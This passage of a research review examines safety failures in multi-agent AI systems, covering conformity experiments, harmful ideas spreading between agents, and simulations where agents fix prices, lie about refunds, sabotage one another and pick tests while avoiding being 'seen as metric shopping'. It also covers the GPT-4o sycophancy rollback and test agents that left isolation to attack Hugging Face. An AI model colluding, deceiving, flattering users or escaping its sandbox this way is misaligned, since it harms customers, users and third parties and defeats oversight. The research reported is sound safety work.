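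Other results suggest that the gap depends on what the agents are doing and the conditions they work in. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that delegating work to an identical model left error rates about the same, while delegating to a weaker model raised them. In *Workerville* (2026), which draws on research into employee misconduct, changing one organisational condition from good to bad raised rates of unsafe behaviour by 21 to 48 percentage points across six models. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), which looked for a loss of effort in groups and did not measure ethics, found that groups were less accurate on reasoning problems, and that accuracy fell further when all the agents came from one model family.

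All these experiments put agents in teams after training them separately. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to work as a team. A chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and every agent was trained on the team's total reward. The trained agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. In the safety tests, none joined a cyberattack or took control from people, and at least 99% of engineer agents refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training went on, agents became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to people outside the team. In a third test, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They have not tested this, but they plan to reward reporting in future work.

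## Experiments on how models sway one another

Agents in a team sometimes accept another agent's suggestion that they would have rejected alone. This is easier to measure with factual questions, because a model either keeps a correct answer or gives it up. In experiments with small models, many gave up correct answers when other models agreed on a wrong one. This weakness does not seem to originate in preference tuning, since untuned base models have it too.

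### Three models that agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, ran the most detailed test. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They chose 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy for which the model, when asked alone, gave the correct answer a probability above 80%. For each question, they picked one wrong answer and had three other small models write short arguments for it. They then asked Llama the question again with these arguments included.

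The researchers also varied where the arguments seemed to come from. A chat model's input is a series of messages, with labels that distinguish the user's words from the model's earlier output and from tool results.

| How the wrong answer reached the model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments, with no statement that they agree | 36% |
| A user insists on it, and no other models appear | 44% |
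| Three named models argue for it and agree | 76% |
| Three unnamed arguments, with a statement that they agree | 81% |
| Three named models, presented as the model's own earlier output | 98% |
| Three named models, presented as a tool's output | 98% |

The statement of agreement mattered far more than the names. Message length did not explain the effect, because padding the user's assertion to the same length raised flips only to 46%. Deliberately poor arguments from named models flipped 30% of answers in the user's message, but at least 93% when presented as the model's own output or a tool's. This is a concern for pipelines, where another model's work may well arrive through a tool.

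These percentages are based on the model's internal state, not its written answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo recorded that state when the model answered without pressure, and found the typical pattern for each answer letter. They counted a flip when the state under pressure was closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer. They also made the model choose a letter immediately, without reasoning first. When they removed that constraint and measured the patterns again, four models that all argued for the wrong answer flipped 68% of answers instead of 80%. But the method then also registered flips on 8% of questions when all four models argued for the correct answer. The ranking of the conditions is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

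The rates also differ greatly between models. Named peers flipped 87% of Mistral 7B's correct answers, 15% of Gemma 2 9B's and 8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier output, the rates rose to 100%, 49% and 43%.

### What one dissenter changes

Replacing one of the three wrong arguments with a correct one reduced the flip rate from 76% to 5% for named peers, from 98% to 25% for the model's own output, and from 98% to 44% for a tool's output. A dissenter who stated the correct answer without reasons achieved 80–90% of the reduction. The model was responding mostly to which answers had support, not to how well they were argued.

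With four other models, the amount of agreement needed to flip an answer depended on where their arguments appeared. When the arguments were in the user's message, three wrong models against one correct one flipped 13% of answers, while four wrong models flipped 80%. When the same arguments appeared as the model's own output, three wrong models against one correct one flipped 60%.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried five warnings in the model's instructions. The best one cut flips by 65 points against named peers, but by only 14 points against a bare assertion that mentioned no other models. Dissent reduced flips under more kinds of pressure. A developer cannot guarantee that a dissenter will be right, but when one model out of four argued for the wrong answer, flips stayed below 13%, whether the arguments came in the user's message or as the model's own output.

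In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had several participants give the same wrong answer before a model's turn. Adding one participant who gave a different answer, also wrong, made the model less likely to follow the majority, especially in the two model families that conformed most. Models also conformed more on questions where they were initially less confident.

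### Where the wrong answer takes over

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find out at which layers the arguments influence the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers, each of which updates an internal state. The researchers ran the model once on the question alone and once with the arguments added. They then copied the state at one layer from the first run into the second and let the later layers finish. If this restores the correct answer, the arguments have little further influence after that layer. If it changes nothing, the influence enters later.

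Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, while copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The influence therefore enters mainly between layers 14 and 18. Mistral 7B gave nearly the same result. Within those layers, almost all of the effect came from attention, which moves information between places in the text.

Further tests suggested that pressure weakens the features the model normally uses to answer, rather than activating a separate mechanism for agreeing. Resetting the most affected features lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 22 points but raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 4, so this explanation is incomplete.

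### Models without preference tuning

Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the experiment on the base versions of four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that flipped in the base version and then in the tuned one:

| Family | Named peers | Unnamed arguments that agree | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 76 | 91 → 81 | 100 → 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 → 87 | 74 → 57 | 96 → 100 |
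| Gemma 2 9B | 57 → 15 | 50 → 25 | 57 → 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 → 8 | 8 → 11 | 92 → 43 |

Each version was tested only on questions it could answer correctly, so the two figures in a cell come from somewhat different sets of questions. On questions both versions could answer correctly, the base model switched to a wrong answer at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were Mistral's responses to named peers and to its own supposed output. The wrong answer also overtook the correct one at nearly the same layer in the base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

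This is good evidence that a model can have the weakness without any preference tuning. The evidence that tuning reduces it is more mixed. After tuning, Gemma improved a great deal, and so did Qwen when the arguments appeared as its own output, but Mistral became much more responsive to named peers. Base models also have not learned to treat a conversation as turns between a user and an assistant, so the "own output" condition may not be comparable between base and tuned models.

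Zhu and colleagues had earlier compared base and tuned versions of similar models from the same four families. The tuned versions conformed less in all four, although the difference was small for Mistral and Qwen, which conformed little to begin with.

### Why RLHF can still amplify sycophancy

These results need not conflict with the amplification theorem, which predicts that optimisation will make agreement more common when the learned reward favours it. The theorem concerns endorsing a user's false belief, which labelers may reward because it seems supportive. Accepting three other models' answer to a history question is a different behaviour, and ordinary comparisons may contain no reward for it.

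Forms of sycophancy that look alike can have different origins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that distinguishes deferring to a view in the prompt from abandoning a correct answer when someone merely challenges it. The second behaviour was largely absent from base models and appeared after tuning.

Shapira and colleagues compare a model before and after it is optimised against a reward, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo compare a base model with a finished one, which has also learned from demonstrations. Demonstrations could make a model more resistant to pressure, and preference tuning could then undo part of that gain.

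Measurements of separate training stages partly support this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open model families and found that base models often gave up correct answers under pressure and versions trained on demonstrations did so less. On questions of opinion, preference tuning then raised sycophancy by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 and 2.2 points in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added another 11.7 points in Olmo 3. The size of the preference-tuning effect evidently depends on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a larger one, with preference tuning more than doubling sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

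Flips are also hard to interpret because they can have two causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because a claim had a large effect on it or because it held the answer weakly. Training after the base stage changes how firmly a model holds its answer far more than it changes the effect of a claim.

Some of the apparent benefit of tuning may be greater confidence rather than greater resistance to other models. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 85% and a tuned model gives it 99%, with the rest on the wrong answer, so that both pass Kumarappan and Mujoo's 80% threshold. If pressure lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by the same amount, 3, in both models, the base model's probability falls to 22% and it flips to the wrong answer, while the tuned model's probability falls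 only to 83%.

All the models in these two base-versus-tuned comparisons have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Size alone does not predict how a model responds to a majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that the number of opposing voices hardly affected Llama 3 70B but significantly affected Qwen2 72B.

### When discussion improves accuracy

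Discussion can also correct mistakes. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on its own, $f$ the share of its correct answers that discussion spoils, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that discussion corrects. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,g$$

which is an improvement only if $g/f > a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 80% must have its wrong answers corrected at more than four times the rate at which its correct ones are spoiled. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for discussion to help.

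Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that the model could already answer correctly, so they measured $f$ and not $g$. They also measured $f$ in the worst case, when every other model is wrong in the same way. That case is rare if the models' errors are independent and more common if they tend to make the same errors. The experiment therefore does not show that debate lowers accuracy overall.

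The effect of a correct dissenter is the best evidence here for review. It suggests that a panel is more useful if its members answer before seeing one another's views and someone passes on their disagreements. But disagreement helps only if it reaches an agent that will act on it, and peer review did not reliably close the safety gap in Srinivasan and colleagues' coding teams.

### The order in which agents speak

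The order in which models speak also affects their discussion. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents built from the same model. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last agent made the decision.

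When only the order of the roles changed, the approval rate ranged from 36% to 95% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 71.5% to 93% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first. The order also determined who made the final decision, so the spread reflects not only the first speaker's influence.

Later agents in the small model's groups corrected about 20% of earlier errors. In the large models' groups, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make these problems worse. The error-correction figures fit that conclusion, but the effect of reordering was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

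When the agents judged each application separately and a fifth agent combined their views, order no longer affected the result. With the small model, however, this design approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The large model also approved most applications, but it still distinguished between them, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

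Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on how agents interact and not on alignment. They varied what each agent saw and who decided, and their results support the importance of interaction. The experiments cannot rule out a role for alignment, because they did not vary RLHF or any other training.

### Majorities that sustain themselves

A group can also hold a position mainly because most of its members already hold it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured this for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent learned what all the others thought and chose a side. Let $m$ be the share of agents on one side minus the share on the other. The probability that an agent chose the first side was close to

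$$P(m) = \sigma\big(2c\,(m+h)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own leaning towards that side.

With $c = 2$, a large group that starts almost unanimously against its own leaning will stay there for a long time if $h$ is below about 0.27. If the leaning is stronger, the group returns to it. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma 3 27B could get stuck. On some topics it never did, such as energy, where groups always came back to favouring renewables over fossil fuels.

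Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect in the same range. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new position. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons, so the setting was much simpler than a debate. "Misalignment" here means departing from the view the group would otherwise reach, which need not be harmful.

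### Safety instructions in two languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested whether telling agents to behave safely protects a group. Groups of ten agents were placed in a fictional residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many agents, from none to all, were told to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

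Fukui scored each conversation with an index, based mostly on keywords, that rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective language. In English, groups in which every agent had the safety instructions scored 1.84 standard deviations lower than groups without them, a large improvement. In Japanese, they scored 0.77 standard deviations higher, an effect Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

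The Japanese result is much less certain. It comes from comparing 15 runs with 15 others (p = 0.038), and Fukui had not predicted it. A later study found the English benefit in three model families, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The safety instructions were also in English in both conditions, so the Japanese agents had to work across two languages.

The index is debatable, because an agent that thinks privately about a disturbing event raises the score even if it does nothing wrong. In one late scene, Japanese groups with full safety instructions refused 74% of the time, compared with 52% for groups without them. Fukui argues that the agents in these refusals appealed to group harmony instead of confronting particular acts. That may be a weakness, but it is not the same as the instructions making the agents more harmful.

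As in the credit experiment, the models' training stayed the same. Fukui changed the agents' prompts, so a reversal would be evidence about safety instructions, not RLHF.

### Ideas that spread between agents

An agent might also adopt a harmful goal from another agent and then pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a team of six coding agents and in a long chain of agents that met in pairs. Between meetings, each agent in the chain kept its files but lost the rest of its memory. The researchers used a language model to develop messages that encouraged agents to adopt an idea and share it, and kept the versions that spread best.

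Some ideas spread through both systems, including a few harmful ones. If an agent passes on an idea in a fraction $p$ of its meetings, the idea tends to spread more widely when each agent meets more than $1/p$ others. The most successful messages spread in roughly half of meetings, so about two contacts per agent would be enough. But many ideas became milder as agents reworded them.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Newer and more capable models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Agents with a task were less likely to spread an idea, mostly because the work distracted them.

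A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely, even against messages the researchers developed to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had contacted them to drop the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found attempts to spread ideas this way but no clear success. They describe the risk as real but currently limited, and Anderson likewise takes their results to show that it is easy to mitigate for now.

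They also expect training against jailbreaks to help, because a harmful idea has to overcome the same safeguards as a jailbreak. If so, one model's safety training would protect a larger system, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

The experiments may understate the danger from a more determined attacker, because the researchers developed their messages mainly against two models and did not use established jailbreak techniques. They also warn that an idea could be hard to remove once many agents had adopted it, since any agent that kept it could spread it again.

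## Simulations of agents with competing or conflicting goals

A group of agents can do harm even if no agent picks up a bad idea from another. Each may be following ordinary instructions from its own user, and the harm comes from how those instructions interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several simulations of this kind, all with Claude models.

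### Sellers that fixed prices

Three to eight agents played a pricing game based on Bertrand competition, an economic model in which sellers compete on price alone. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so a seller who charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market. Over a single round, this pushes the price down to cost. Repeated rounds can change the result. Suppose $n$ sellers charge the same high price and share a profit of $\Pi$ per round, and another round follows with probability $\delta$. A seller who keeps to the price earns $\Pi/n$ each round, or $\Pi/\big(n(1-\delta)\big)$ in total. A seller who undercuts the others earns almost $\Pi$ once, then nothing if they respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping to the price is therefore at least as profitable when

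$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

which is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. An agent that cares only about profit has a good reason to collude if it expects the game to last.

When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In this game, the agents served their own users well at the customers' expense.

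When the agents could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also arrive at identical prices if they competed fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far above cost the prices settled, which Anthropic does not report.

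### Copies that make the same choice

In another simulation, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

The prisoner's dilemma explains why an agent might keep resending its requests. The damage also depends on how many agents do it at once, and copies of a model tend to act alike. Anthropic points out that only three things distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the software around it, and its context, meaning the text it has received so far. If all three are similar, agents often make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options:

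- Of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Agents told to build something impressive could talk to one another, but more than half of them built one of the same two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.
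- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for a shared system. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of sending a job in a given minute, and the system can handle 20 jobs a minute. If the agents decide independently, they send 10 jobs on average and exceed 20 in less than 0.1% of minutes. If they always make the same decision, they still send 10 on average, but all 100 jobs arrive together in 10% of minutes. More generally, if every pair of agents has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of jobs is

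$$N p\,(1-p)\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $p$ is each agent's chance of sending a job. With 100 agents, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large. Each agent behaves the same way on average in all these cases, so testing one agent cannot reveal the difference.

Consistency is usually good in a single model because it makes test results a better guide to later behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that Anthropic's more capable models behave more consistently across reruns and differently worded versions of a scenario. The same trend could make a population of copies more likely to fail at the same time.

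Preference tuning may add to the uniformity, since Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. But Anthropic did not run these simulations with untuned models, and shared parameters alone could produce much of the effect.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to be less uniform, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Copies can also specialise, as 45 of them did when they shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and concentrated on different types of flaw. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules might prevent flooding, but it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

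### When one agent holds the deciding fact

Agents can also fail as a group when their interests don't conflict. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a type of task from research on human groups. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, and each knows a different point in B's favour. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, but together they know four points for B. They will find the better candidate only if they share what the others don't know and take one another's information seriously.

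Groups of four copies of a model discussed similar choices about hiring, investment and property, then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. A majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups using Claude Mythos 5, and 17–36% of the time in groups using other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it.

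Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of the models' groups did about as well as chance or worse. Human groups make the same mistake. Their members either never mention facts that only they know or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, one correct dissenter greatly reduced the pressure of a majority, but here the potential dissenter first had to realise that its information mattered.

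Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that telling agents to trust one another more would not be a safe remedy. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

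Anthropic concludes that making agents more trusting or more sceptical in general would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. People rely on institutions to manage the same trade-off. For example, a seller with a bad reputation loses business, and a court can discount testimony from a witness with something to gain. Agents mostly lack such institutions, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust others without new ones.

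### Three agents with incompatible orders

The most hostile behaviour came from a simulation in which each instruction was harmless by itself. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. The agents did not initially know about one another. They had four hours and enough control over the shared machine to interfere with one another's work.

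With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent forced the others out, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never settled. In 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With this many runs, chance cannot explain the difference.

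How a run ended leaves out much of what the agents did. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

The users also would not always have wanted a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one, the agent assigned to use Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded and abandoned their users' orders. In other runs, agents apologised, removed what they had done and asked a person to intervene. This was better, because only the users could decide which order should take priority.

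Testing one agent alone with one of these orders might have revealed part of the problem even without any conflict, since a model that overrides obstacles when working alone may well do the same to other agents. But single-agent results are an imperfect guide. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, yet agents running Mythos 5 nearly always made peace eventually.

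The set-up is artificial, but Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. Ordinary access controls would have prevented most of the damage, because agents cannot make conflicting changes to a program if only one of them has permission to edit it.

### Vending-Bench and the effect of training

Those simulations compare finished models, so they do not show which part of training matters. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, provides some evidence on that question. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with and message one another. Mythos Preview was tested with instructions, quoted in the profile *Andon Labs*,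 that included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview engaged in deceptive or power-seeking business practices, including fixing prices, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

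Anthropic gives a partial explanation in the system card for Opus 4.8. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs tested the new model and found no cases of the earlier deception or power-seeking.

Only some of the behaviours stopped after the change, although Anderson writes that they "disappeared". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run, it agreed to a competitor's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly".

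The change also made the model worse at protecting its user's interests. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "High" setting, the gap narrowed to $5,787 against $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so removing the training probably doesn't explain the whole loss at the highest setting. Even so, training that helps an agent resist exploitation may also teach it to exploit others.

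This is fairly good evidence that changing one model's training can change how it treats other agents. But the comparison is not controlled, because Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways and Anthropic has not published results for the same model with and without the training. Anthropic's explanation is also about the single-player simulation and mentions dishonesty, not cartels. Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel before Opus 4.7 existed, and Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.6 had received similar training.

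The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, had returned to deceptive negotiation. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

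There was little sign of this in tests on single models. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its broad tests of behaviour. The contrast is sharper for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model to date on the automated behavioural audit, which covers a wide range of simulated scenarios. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

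The audit can still be right about behaviour on average, because a competition scored only on profit is a small and unusual part of what these models do. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation, and some reasoned that nobody real would be hurt. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed worried about being penalised. A model that holds back for this reason might behave differently when it expects no penalty.

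Anderson suggests that a different kind of training, which rewards each agent for its apparent contribution to a group, could teach agents to claim credit for others' work or to hide their own so that nobody can copy it. None of the simulations described here tested this prediction.

None of these results isolates the effect of RLHF. Anthropic discusses the training it removed from Opus 4.8 as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment, which suggests that the model was practicing simulated tasks rather than learning from people's comparisons. No simulation included an untuned model as a control. Researchers could run the pricing game or the conflicting-orders simulation with the versions of Olmo 3 saved after each training stage. The base model might be unable to play, but comparing the version trained on demonstrations with the version saved after preference tuning would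 show what preference tuning adds.

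## Records from real use: GPT-4o in 2025 and OpenAI's agents in 2026

Two well-documented incidents at OpenAI show failures outside simulations. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills found ways to contact one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first incident involved a single model, and users' ratings probably helped cause it. The second involved hundreds of agents, and its causes are harder to separate.

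### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model not only praised people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the update, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

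OpenAI's training reward combined several signals, such as whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's behaviour specification, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of a user.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

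A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.2 below a candid one, the starting model flatters 30% of the time, and the optimisation pressure is $\lambda = 10$. Training then reduces flattery to about 5%. Now suppose that each of three changes raises the score of flattery by 0.08. With any one of them, the flattering response still scores lower than the candid one, and the model flatters 11% of the time. With all three, the flattering response scores 0.04 higher than the candid one, and flattery rises to 39%. Even within a single model, changes that look safe when tested one at a time can be unsafe in combination.

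### Why the tests did not stop it

The new model mostly did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its behaviour specification discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before a release measured it. The company gave the good test results and user data more weight than the testers' vague unease, and released the model.

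The user trial was a weak check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. If training on users' approval pushes a model towards flattery, asking more users whether they approve is unlikely to expose the problem. Gao and colleagues could see overoptimisation in their experiments only because they scored the results with a separate model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

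OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

This record links a failure to preference signals fairly directly. OpenAI itself pointed to users' ratings, and that explanation fits both the amplification theorem and the simulations in which Williams and colleagues trained models on such ratings. But OpenAI hedged its explanation and did not report a comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. Restoring the old version reversed every change at once, so the recovery does not show that the ratings caused the failure. The ratings also came from ordinary users reacting to their own conversations,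 so the incident is weaker evidence about RLHF with trained labelers who follow written instructions.

### What flattery does to users

Later experiments help to explain why the trial's users liked the model. In a 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorse users' actions much more often than people do. The survey included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one exchange in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

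To measure the effects, the researchers ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, followed by either a flattering or a candid response from an AI model, and answered as if they were the person involved. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a candid model over eight rounds of conversation. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the flattering model:

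| Rating | Imaginary conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own conflicts. They also held after the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so they were not confined to unusually vulnerable people. The flattering model mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may be one reason for the effects.

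Participants also trusted the flattering model more. OpenAI's trial had relied on users' approval, so it could have favoured the flattering version even if that version gave worse advice.

Both experiments compared flattering advice with candid advice, and neither included a group that received no advice. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from candour making them more willing. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and again find that a single flattering interaction is enough to have an effect.

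### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The agents in the 2026 incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by producing a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help in a shared internal service. Other agents found the request and replied, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them some private data and wide access to the company's systems. No person had told the agents to communicate with each other or to attack Hugging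 Face.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading.

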